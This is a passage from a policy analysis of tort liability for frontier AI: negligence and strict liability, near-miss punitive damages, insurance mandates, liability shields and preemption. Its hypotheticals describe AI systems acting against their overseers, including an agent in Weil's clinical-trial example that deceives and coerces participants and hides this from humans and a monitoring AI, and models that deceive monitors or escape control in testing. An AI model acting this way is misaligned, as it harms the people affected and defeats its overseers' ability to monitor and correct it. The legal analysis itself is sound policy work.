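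He also disputes the claim that negligence cannot limit how much of an activity a company does, because releasing a model despite a serious remaining danger can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The precedent offers limited support because a frontier model, unlike such a drug, has many harmless uses. His evidence from current lawsuits is more persuasive. He found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about misaligned behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions, perhaps because a jury would be unlikely to sympathise with a company that released something it could not control.

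A legislature could limit strict liability to especially dangerous capabilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could define them clearly. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify. A model that finds flaws in complicated software, or only in simple software, is harder to classify. Defenders also need to find such flaws, so releasing the model might prevent more attacks than it enables.

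Negligence also covers models that a company uses internally, fails to protect from theft or gives away. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company uses an unreleased model to sell subscriptions online, and the model encourages a man's delusions until he attacks his brother. The brother can sue for negligence but probably not under products liability. Negligence's wider coverage is a much weaker argument against strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities than against products liability, because a legislature could apply the abnormally dangerous activities rule to training and internal use too.

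Victims often cannot prove that an attacker used a particular open-weight model, because no company has the logs. Either rule therefore gives a developer a perverse reason to publish its weights. Under negligence, however, the developer also has to consider that a jury might find the publication careless, which is irrelevant under strict liability. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that when losses are large enough to bankrupt the developer, strict liability gives it little reason to make them smaller, whereas under negligence extra care improves its chance of owing nothing.

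### A malfunction doctrine and a wider duty

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but would extend it. In the earlier example, an AI agent emptied a pensioner's bank account after a user told it to make money. Her loss is purely economic, so a court might hold that the developer owed her no duty of care. He would have courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person took them. The duty would also cover serious emotional harm, such as the distress of a child whom a chatbot draws into a sexualised conversation.

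The pensioner would still have to prove that the developer was careless. A proposed "behavioral malfunction doctrine" would make this easier. It is based on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. If a model does something that closely resembles a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury with no other evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

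The stronger version would come close to strict liability for rogue agents, because a developer that cannot explain its model's behaviour may struggle to show that it was careful. The developer could still escape liability with good evidence of its testing, so it would have a reason to test. The doctrine would probably help victims less in the grid case, where the model did what its user asked. They could argue that the model malfunctioned by complying, since its developer had intended it to refuse, but courts might not want to treat every failure of a safeguard as a sign of carelessness.

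### The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill

In July, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to apply the Restatement tests. The Future of Life Institute (2024) had recommended strict liability for the most advanced systems and a rebuttable presumption of negligence for somewhat less capable ones. The new bill has no such middle tier.

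Strict liability would apply only to catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

The four-day blackout would qualify under the second heading even if nobody had died. The poison-gas attack that killed twelve train passengers would not qualify, so the victims' families would still need to bring a negligence or product liability claim.

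The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models, which makes the bill much broader than its title suggests. Suppose a company's chatbots answer medical questions from hundreds of millions of people. In one year, their plausible mistakes lead to 100 deaths, while their good advice saves 5,000 lives. The company would be strictly liable for the 100 deaths, so it would have a strong reason to stop answering medical questions. A legislature could avoid this by counting only deaths from one event or a connected series of events.

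The bill applies to developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, a bracketed figure that each state could change. It does not require the model that caused the harm to have crossed this threshold, although the Future of Life Institute describes the covered models as ones trained above it. A developer that has trained one model above the threshold could therefore be liable for its smaller models too. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold, the bill would cover many of the Claude models that SB 1047 would have missed.

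Victims would still have to prove causation. SB 1047 covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", while this bill covers harm "caused by" a model. The grid developer could argue that the stranger caused the blackout. The institute evidently means to cover misuse, since its summary cites help with developing a bioweapon as an example, but the bill should say so.

The open-weight rule also needs clearer drafting. For five years after release, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derivative. But the bill's general rule has no five-year limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable. If the open-weight rule replaces the general one, the bill treats developers that give up control of their models more leniently than those that keep it. If both rules apply, the five-year limit has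 little effect.

The bill would make only frontier developers liable. It exempts independent businesses that build on their models, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, although other laws would still apply to them. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect full damages from any one of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to each one's contribution to the harm. Developers could not use contracts to pass the liability to their customers or to force victims into arbitration.

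Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering their injury. The attorney general could seek injunctions and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for disruption of critical infrastructure. But it is unclear what a developer could violate before a catastrophe, because the liability section prohibits nothing and requires no precautions. An attorney general who learned that a developer was about to release a dangerous model without safeguards would probably have no case under this bill, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed a suit to stop the release.

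### Whether courts can judge a release

The choice between the two rules depends mainly on whether courts can judge a developer's decision to release a model. If they can, negligence is better. A court could weigh the fourth model's expected harm against its benefits to everyone, including people who pay nothing for them, and hold the developer liable only if the expected harm was greater. Shavell's objection would then be much weaker, because the duty of care would cover how many models a developer releases.

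If courts cannot judge whether the fourth model should be released, a careful developer could release it and owe nothing after a catastrophe, because the victims could not prove that the developer should have withheld it. Courts seem more likely to have this difficulty when the risk is catastrophic. The two experts in the earlier example made fairly similar estimates and still disagreed about a $20 million safeguard. Withholding a model involves much larger sums, and the benefits are as hard to estimate as the risk.

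Even then, strict liability is better only if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it suppresses. That is probably not true of medical advice. A developer can often block help with biological weapons and keep most of the model's useful functions, so the public would lose relatively little under strict liability. Hacking is a harder case because the utility's engineers need much of the same help as the stranger. A legislature could reasonably apply strict liability to mass deaths from biological weapons and leave cyberattacks to negligence, perhaps with Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine for agents that attack on their own.

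## Losses larger than the developer can pay

A developer held liable for a catastrophe may be unable to pay the damages. A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. The usual example is an uninsured driver with no savings, but a large enough loss would make any company judgment-proof.

### Why a good precaution may not pay

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion. But victims could collect at most $100 billion, because shareholders are not personally liable for a company's debts. The developer's expected liability is therefore only $100 million. If it could remove the risk for $300 million, the public would be far better off, but the developer would spend three times what it saved in expected damages.

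A startup has even less to lose. If it were worth $50 million and released an equally dangerous biology model, its expected liability would be $50,000.

The largest developers look much richer than the one in the example. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports the biggest share offering ever by initial proceeds. But that valuation reflects future profits, most of which would vanish after a catastrophe. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds before the offering at about $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In a bankruptcy, its suppliers would compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

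Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this problem is somewhat less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a precaution saves the developer money only if it reduces the damages the developer expects to pay. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so even a partial precaution can save it the whole $100 million. The table assumes that a court would correctly find each precaution necessary.

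| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Developer's saving under strict liability | Developer's saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the risk | $300 million | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cuts the chance of catastrophe by three quarters | $90 million | $750 million | $75 million | $100 million |
| Halves the size of the loss | $20 million | $500 million | Nothing | $100 million |

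The developer takes the second and third precautions only under a negligence rule. The third saves it nothing under strict liability because either a $500 billion loss or a $1 trillion loss would bankrupt it. Neither rule makes it take the first. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill would therefore give this developer good incentives to prevent a $2 billion blackout but poor incentives to prevent a $1 trillion disaster.

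A statutory cap on penalties, such as SB 1047's, has the same effect at a much lower sum, however rich the developer is.

### Weil's remedy

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes charging developers for the risk of damages too large to collect, while they can still pay. If a model does limited harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

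Suppose the uncollectable risk has an expected value of $1 billion, slightly more than the $900 million in the example, and the release has a 1-in-10 chance of producing a near miss. Each near miss should then carry $10 billion in punitive damages. Before the release, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion in punitive damages, the same amount as the uncollectable risk. The $300 million precaution would now be well worth taking if it also prevented near misses.

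In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each injured participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

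That award is too small unless the near miss was almost certain. If the deployment had only a 1-in-10 chance of producing one, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The court would have to divide the $2 billion by that chance, as in the first calculation, and award $20 billion.

The developer must also be able to pay the award. If the uncollectable risk is worth $1 billion and the chance of a near miss is 1 in 1,000, the right award is $1 trillion, which is again more than the developer could pay. A developer worth $100 billion could pay the full award for the same risk only if the chance of a near miss were at least 1 in 100.

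### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

Weil acknowledges that American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove in an AI case. SB 1047 kept a similar requirement, so its punitive damages clause would not have provided the remedy he proposes. He would drop the requirement and allow punitive damages for ordinary negligence or under strict liability. State courts or legislatures could make this change.

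The second obstacle is that courts, concerned about due process, are reluctant to approve punitive damages that are a large multiple of compensation. Weil replies that some precedents support large multiples. The best is probably *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation. TXO had brought a baseless lawsuit to gain control of oil and gas rights, and the leading opinion took account of how much its victims would have lost if it had succeeded.

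Later decisions are much less favourable to Weil. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. In the clinical trial example, a limit of nine times compensation would allow $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion that Weil calculates. Under the same limit, a near miss would have to cause more than $1.1 billion of harm before a court could award $10 billion in punitive damages.

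*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be an even bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not parties to the case, and explained that the relevant potential harm is harm to the plaintiff. Almost all of Weil's hypothetical $1 trillion loss would fall on people outside the case. State courts and legislatures can drop the malice requirement, but they cannot change these federal limits.

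A legislature might do better to make the payment a civil penalty owed to the state, which can sue on behalf of everyone the model endangered. The penalty would still have to comply with the constitutional ban on excessive fines. A court might accept that a fine can be proportionate to risk as well as actual harm, but a $10 billion fine for a $10 million injury would severely test that argument.

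### Disputed probabilities

The jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI, and one expert testified that the experiment had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, while another put the chance at 1 in 100,000. If the chance of a near miss was 1 in 10, punitive damages would be about $10 billion under the first estimate and about $100 million under the second. The experts might also disagree about the chance of a near miss.

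Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem and has encouraged AI safety researchers to develop better ways of estimating such risks. But he replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate, even if nobody writes it down, because without one nobody can tell which precautions are worth taking. A jury would also know more than a regulator who had to decide before release, because the jury could learn from how the system failed.

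Regulators also need estimates, as the first reply shows, but rough ones are often enough. If a $100,000 test is worthwhile at either expert's figure, the regulator can require it without deciding between them, whereas a jury setting punitive damages has to choose a figure.

The second reply is stronger when an incident reveals something new, for example that a model will deceive its monitor. But jurors who have just heard about a failure may overestimate how likely a worse one was, and the developer could reasonably argue that the incident stayed small because its other safeguards worked. Random errors by juries would do little damage to developers' incentives, because developers respond to the average award they expect, but consistently awarding too much or too little would do more.

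AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes borrowing a method from the federal terrorism insurance programme. The government describes a hypothetical attack, such as a bomb in a shipping container that destroys much of a port, and insurers estimate the total loss. A similar exercise for AI would give courts better estimates of the losses from a catastrophe, but courts would still need to know how likely the catastrophe was.

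### Missing warnings and suppressed incidents

Some catastrophes may happen without a near miss. A model that is good at deception might behave well until it has a chance to do enormous harm. Someone who uses a model to develop a biological weapon might work in secret until the attack succeeds. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that punitive damages would not work in such cases, because the developer would pay nothing before the catastrophe and would not pay in full after it.

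His remedy seems better suited to rogue agents. OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, so such warnings are not rare. But many of these incidents harmed nobody, and a court could not award punitive damages without an injured plaintiff.

Near-miss damages could also encourage the wrong precautions. Suppose the $100 billion developer could spend $50 million on a filter that prevents most small, visible failures. The filter would cut the chance of a near miss from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 but leave the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. The developer might buy it instead of the precaution that prevents both, which still costs $300 million.

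| Developer's choice | Spending | Expected compensation after a catastrophe | Expected punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $100 million | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Suppress small failures | $50 million | $100 million | $100 million | $250 million |
| Remove the catastrophic risk | $300 million | $0 | $0 | $300 million |

The developer chooses the filter, which leaves the public no safer and less likely to get a warning. A court could correct this by raising the award for each near miss to $100 billion, because the filter makes near misses ten times rarer, but an award that size would take everything the developer has. The jury would also have to work out what the filter had done.

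If a developer faced $10 billion in damages for a near miss, hiding the incident would be cheaper than preventing it. The developer would have a strong reason not to investigate suspicious logs closely, and SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would do little to make it report what it found.

Weil accepts that the cheapest ways of preventing small harms might not reduce catastrophic risk proportionately. He sees no strong reason to expect this, or catastrophes without warning, but says that either could justify other policies. His optimism is more plausible where small and large failures have the same cause. For example, better isolation of test environments would prevent both minor and disastrous escapes, whereas training a model to stop making embarrassing mistakes might prevent only minor failures.

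### Compulsory insurance

Another way to charge the developer before a catastrophe is to require it to buy insurance. If the developer in the example had to carry $1 trillion of coverage, a fair premium would be $1 billion. An insurer that could verify the $300 million precaution would charge almost nothing once the developer had taken it, so the developer would take the precaution to save on the premium.

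Weil supports insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or its investors to set aside enough money. This would give a more cautious company a say in the decision, which matters if the developer's own managers are too optimistic.

### The nuclear model

The United States has required liability insurance for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers could not cover the worst possible accident, and companies were unwilling to build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. The operator of a large plant must now buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that total,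 and Congress decides what further help to give the victims.

After an accident that the federal regulator classes as extraordinary, the operator is strictly liable, meaning that it cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful. Liability is capped, and the operator's insurance also covers anyone else who may be liable, such as the company that built the reactor, so in practice that insurance pays all the compensation.

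Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes applying the same principles to frontier AI. The developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable to the victims. In the grid case, victims could not sue a business that resold access to the model, and insurers would not need to reserve money for separate claims against that business. The developer's liability would be capped, and the developer would have to buy insurance.

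Trout argues for requiring developers to carry insurance partly because those that most underestimate the danger may be the ones that succeed, since they move fastest. A premium makes even these developers pay now for an uncertain future loss. The requirement also prevents the safest developers from going without coverage and leaving insurers with only the worst risks.

He also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on nuclear liability cover, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. Another insurer, owned jointly by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief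 executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

The cap is the weakest part of the proposal. Trout defends it by pointing out that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above those assets, backed by insurance, is an improvement. He thinks a cap much greater than about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful, but in the example a higher cap could make the developer more careful. With $200 billion of cover, a fair premium is $200 million, and the developer still would not spend $300 million to avoid it. It would if the cover exceeded $300 billion, or if the insurer charged enough extra for uncertainty.

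Weil objects that a cap makes the public bear the part of the risk that matters most. Price-Anderson operates alongside strict safety regulation, which he thinks has made nuclear power very safe while almost stopping its growth. Nobody can yet write rules that would make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so he wants developers and their insurers to bear the whole risk. But if insurers will not cover the whole risk, his requirement becomes a ban on any model whose developer cannot cover it alone. Trout would accept a public backstop, in which the government reinsures or indemnifies losses that no private insurer can bear.

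### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, since the insurer pays for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines whether insurance reduces harm overall. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, though the company did not fund the research.

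Trout's answer depends first on how badly the company would behave without insurance. If an uninsured company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only weaken its incentives. Insurers can help more where a company is judgment-proof, competition pushes it to cut corners, it expects a government bailout, or its managers are overconfident. Among frontier developers, Trout identifies a race for market share, too little spending on safety research that rivals could copy, the harm that one company's disaster would do to the whole industry's reputation, and the overconfidence of a young industry.

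The second condition is that insurers actually control the risk. They can inspect a company, charge it more for bad practices, make it bear part of each loss or refuse to cover it. Trout also collects cases in which insurers failed, by underpricing risk to win customers or by encouraging policyholders to comply superficially and hide information.

He expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that injure people other than the company's customers. Customers can punish a company for a bad product by leaving, but the ventilator patient in the grid case had no such power. He therefore recommends a narrow mandate to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer or a mutual owned by its policyholders. Developers could not satisfy the mandate with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because the company would still bear the risk.

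Suppose five developers each pledged $40 billion to a mutual insurer. Victims could collect up to $200 billion, and each developer would have a reason to object to a rival's careless release. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, though it might charge too much.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent than nuclear power. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers push policyholders to reduce risk as well as price it. An AI insurer would have the same problem if it could not check whether a developer's safeguards worked.

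### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed an S-1, the document a company must give US regulators before selling shares to the public. In the October version, which it amended in November before the sale, Anthropic acknowledges that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a broader warning that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

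Companies list remote dangers in these filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. But other evidence suggests that insurance is scarce. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much insurance as it might need for litigation. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement was 0.15% of a $1 trillion loss.

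Requiring developers to have $1 trillion of cover would probably amount to a ban on frontier models. A requirement of a few billion dollars would be easier to meet and would help the victims of a four-day blackout, but it would barely change a developer's incentive to prevent a disaster a hundred times worse.

### Acting before harm

The state can get around the limit on what a developer can pay by penalising it for skipping a precaution instead of for causing a catastrophe. Suppose inspectors would catch the $100 billion developer half the time if it skipped the $300 million precaution. A penalty of just over $400 million would make it comply, because the expected penalty of just over $200 million plus the expected liability of $100 million would exceed the cost of the precaution. The developer can easily pay $400 million, whereas if the state acted only after a catastrophe, it would have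 to collect more than $300 billion to create the same incentive.

A court can issue an injunction ordering a developer to withhold a model whether the developer is worth $50 million or $1.5 trillion. Acting before a catastrophe is also the only way to help the people who would die in it, since damages would go to their families.

Weil replies that regulators would have to choose precautions earlier than a jury would and with less information, and that they are bad at making companies look for new ones. Those are good reasons to keep liability for harms that developers can pay for. They do not help with a loss ten times what the developer can pay, because the threat of damages is then too weak to make it take even well-known precautions.

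SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek an injunction before any harm occurred, but its main penalty required harm or imminent danger. SB 53's $1 million penalty requires neither, but it is far too small to make a developer spend $300 million.

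## Liability shields, safe harbours and federal preemption

Some legislators and developers want to limit a developer's liability after a catastrophe, usually if the developer publishes safety plans or accepts outside inspection. A law that blocks claims is called a liability shield, and one that protects only companies meeting stated conditions is called a safe harbour. Congress could also protect developers by overriding the state laws under which most victims would sue.

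### How much protection a shield gives

From the strongest protection to the weakest, a legislature could choose:

- *full immunity*, so that victims cannot sue however badly the developer behaved;
- *immunity unless reckless*, so that victims have to show that the developer consciously ignored a serious risk;
- *a presumption of reasonable care*, so that a court assumes a compliant developer was careful until victims prove otherwise;
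- *compliance as evidence*, so that a jury hears that the developer followed the rules and decides how much that matters.

Courts usually treat compliance as evidence already, and SB 1047 would have left that rule alone.

Full immunity is rare even among proposals. The RISE Act, introduced in 2025 by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, comes fairly close. It would shield AI developers from liability for errors that arise when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use AI in their work. PYMNTS reports that a developer would qualify only if it published a model card and key design specifications. The text on Congress.wiki preserves state claims over fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The bill would not protect the grid developer, because the stranger was not a professional serving a client.

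### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois's SB 3444, which the Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have limited the liability of frontier developers. According to PPC Land (2026), a developer would have been immune from liability for a "critical harm" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model.

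The bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention. The developer in the grid example would have had no protection, because the stranger directed the attack himself.

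Under this definition, the families of the twelve train passengers who died in the poison-gas case could still have sued for ordinary carelessness. If the attacker had killed 100 passengers, their families would have had to prove recklessness, so the developer might have owed less for the larger attack. SB 3444 would have given developers that could pay for a catastrophe the same weak incentive to take care as those that could not.

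The conditions would have been easy to meet. The protocol had to summarise seven topics, including testing, risk thresholds and the security of unreleased weights, and the company could redact trade secrets. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, or by complying with a similar framework in another state. Companies covered by California's SB 53 might therefore have gained immunity in Illinois with the frameworks that law already requires them to publish. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill had no means of enforcing the published plan, though a company that ignored its own plan would have given victims some evidence of recklessness.

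OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, a member of its global affairs team, testified that inconsistent state requirements could create friction without making AI much safer. Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates a little, since reckless developers would have remained liable. Weil told Munis that the bill gave developers near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement, which is a fairer description.

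By mid-April OpenAI had shifted its emphasis. A spokesperson told Politico that the company would work with Illinois and other states towards a consistent framework, with penalties for non-compliance like those in California and New York, but did not renounce the shield. Cunningham told the same outlet that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. In July Illinois enacted its disclosure law, SB 315. SB 3444 will lapse with the current General Assembly in January 2027 unless it passes first.

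### Protection in return for inspection

Dean Ball, the policy writer who favoured dividing foreseeable risks by contract, has also proposed a liability shield with more demanding conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to oversee developers. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that the company met a heightened standard of care. In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort over its customers' misuse of its models.

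The private body would oversee the whole company, including its internal models and research practices. Ball prefers this to regulating individual models because developers change them almost weekly and thresholds based on training computation missed some models plainly at the frontier. Anthropic's 2026 training figures support that argument.

The protection does not override consumer protection statutes. It covers only misuse, so it would not help a developer whose agent attacked a utility without being asked. Ball would also deny it to a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. California could still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, since no customer was involved and much of the case rests on consumer law.

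California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, used the same idea but offered weaker protection. The attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models. Under the spring 2025 version, a court hearing a claim for injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the plaintiff could have rebutted that presumption. The bill did not pass that year.

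The presumption of reasonable care would have added little in a negligence suit unless the certificate persuaded the jury, because the victim already has to prove that the developer was careless. It would have mattered more where the developer would otherwise have to prove its own care, as under the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

### A developer that ignores a new warning

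Suppose the developer in the poison-gas case has published everything SB 3444 requires and passes a private inspection in January. In March a researcher emails the company a simple trick that gets the model to explain how to make the gas. Blocking it would cost $200,000, but the company doesn't do so. In June an attacker uses the trick and kills 110 people.

| Rule | What the families have to prove | Likely result |
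|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | No proof is enough | They lose |
| SB 3444 | The company consciously ignored a serious risk | Depends on who read the email |
| Ball's certification | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Uncertain, but better than under SB 3444 |
| SB 813's presumption | A reasonable developer would have blocked the trick | They probably win |
| Compliance as evidence | A reasonable developer would have blocked the trick | They probably win |

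A jury could well find a company reckless if a manager read an email warning of a danger and postponed the fix to protect a launch date. If the email instead sat unread in a shared inbox, the company was careless but probably not reckless, and SB 3444 would have protected it. The rule therefore favours developers whose senior staff never hear about dangers.

Gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care, might cover a frontier developer that had no system for reading warnings. Under Ball's plan, the certifier could also require companies to answer warnings promptly and expel any company that did not. This requirement would help only if the certifier learned about the email before June.

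A legislature could address this by ending the protection for any harm that results when a developer fails to act on a credible warning within, say, two weeks of receiving it. Developers would then have a reason to review the warnings they receive. Courts would still have to decide which warnings were credible, but that is a narrower question than whether a developer's whole approach to safety was reasonable.

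### The case for shields

A developer cannot easily predict what a jury will think of its safeguards. Two juries could hear the experts who disagreed about the $20 million safeguards, believe different ones and reach opposite verdicts about the same model. A certificate would resolve much of this uncertainty before release, which would help the developer budget for safety and an insurer set a premium.

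A safe harbour could also subject developers to oversight that a legislature has failed to impose. A certifier could inspect internal models before an accident, whereas a court normally sees them only afterwards. Ball adds that private bodies could pass safety information between companies that might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

But developers will accept demanding oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits only if they expect to pay substantial damages without that protection. If victims can rarely prove causation or carelessness, the protection is worth little, and companies will join only an undemanding scheme. A legislature that wants Ball's plan to work might have to make developers' ordinary liability stricter first.

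### The case against them

A company that can choose its certifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. Ball says his plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government could withdraw a bad certifier's authorisation. But it might act too late, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient certifier could operate for years before one happens.

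Even an honest certifier sets only a minimum standard. Suppose certification requires $20 million of safeguards, and another $5 million would buy a filter that prevents $15 million of expected harm. Under negligence law, a developer that could pay for the harm would buy the filter, because a court would probably find the developer careless if it didn't. If certification gave full immunity, the developer would save nothing by buying the filter, because it wouldn't be liable for the harm. If certification only created a presumption of reasonable care, victims could still cite the missing filter to rebut it, so the developer would have some reason to do more than the certificate required.

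The presumption is therefore the best of the shields. It gives a careful developer some protection against an unpredictable jury and still leaves the families in the poison-gas case with a realistic claim. But developers gain less from it than from the other shields, so fewer of them would accept inspection to get it.

### What preemption would displace

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can specify the state laws it is displacing (express preemption). Courts can also find that a state rule conflicts with a federal one even if Congress did not mention the state rule.

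The wording of a ban on state AI laws would determine whether it blocks the ventilator patient's family from suing in negligence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a statute stopping states from imposing their own "requirements" on certain medical devices also blocked an injured patient's common-law claims, because a jury that found a device's design careless would in effect be requiring a different design. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), by contrast, the court held that a ban on state boat-safety laws and regulations did not block common-law claims.

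A clause that expressly preserves common-law claims makes federal preemption less likely but does not rule it out. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The federal car-safety statute had such a clause, but the Supreme Court held that her claim was preempted because it conflicted with the regulators' deliberate decision to let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. A frontier developer could cite *Geier* if a federal law let it choose its own precautions, but it would have to show that preserving this choice was an important federal aim. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the court allowed a claim over a seat belt because preserving the manufacturer's choice was not such an aim.

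General consumer law is less vulnerable to preemption. California's Unfair Competition Law covers every kind of business, so a ban aimed at AI laws would normally leave it in force, and Bonta could continue most of his case against OpenAI. If Congress displaced SB 53, he would lose any claim that relied on it to show that a practice was unlawful.

The Trump administration's position makes sense only if existing liability laws survive. In March 2026 it asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Most of the relevant liability law is state law, so a broad preemption clause could remove the protection they want to rely on. Even with those laws in place, it remains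 unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for stopping their models from contributing to harm, Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Would it revive SB 1047's duty? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Partly, through outside verifiers | Discussion draft from June; its successor, the FRONTIER Act, went to committee in July |
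| CLAIM Act | Not its main purpose | No, it concerns lawsuits after harm | Discussion draft from October |
| Anthropic's proposal | Disclosure, evaluation and incident-reporting laws, and state orders suspending models | No | Leaked in October; Anthropic is rewriting part of it |
| Senate draft | State AI laws | Probably, depending on enforcement | Under negotiation, with no published text by mid-September |

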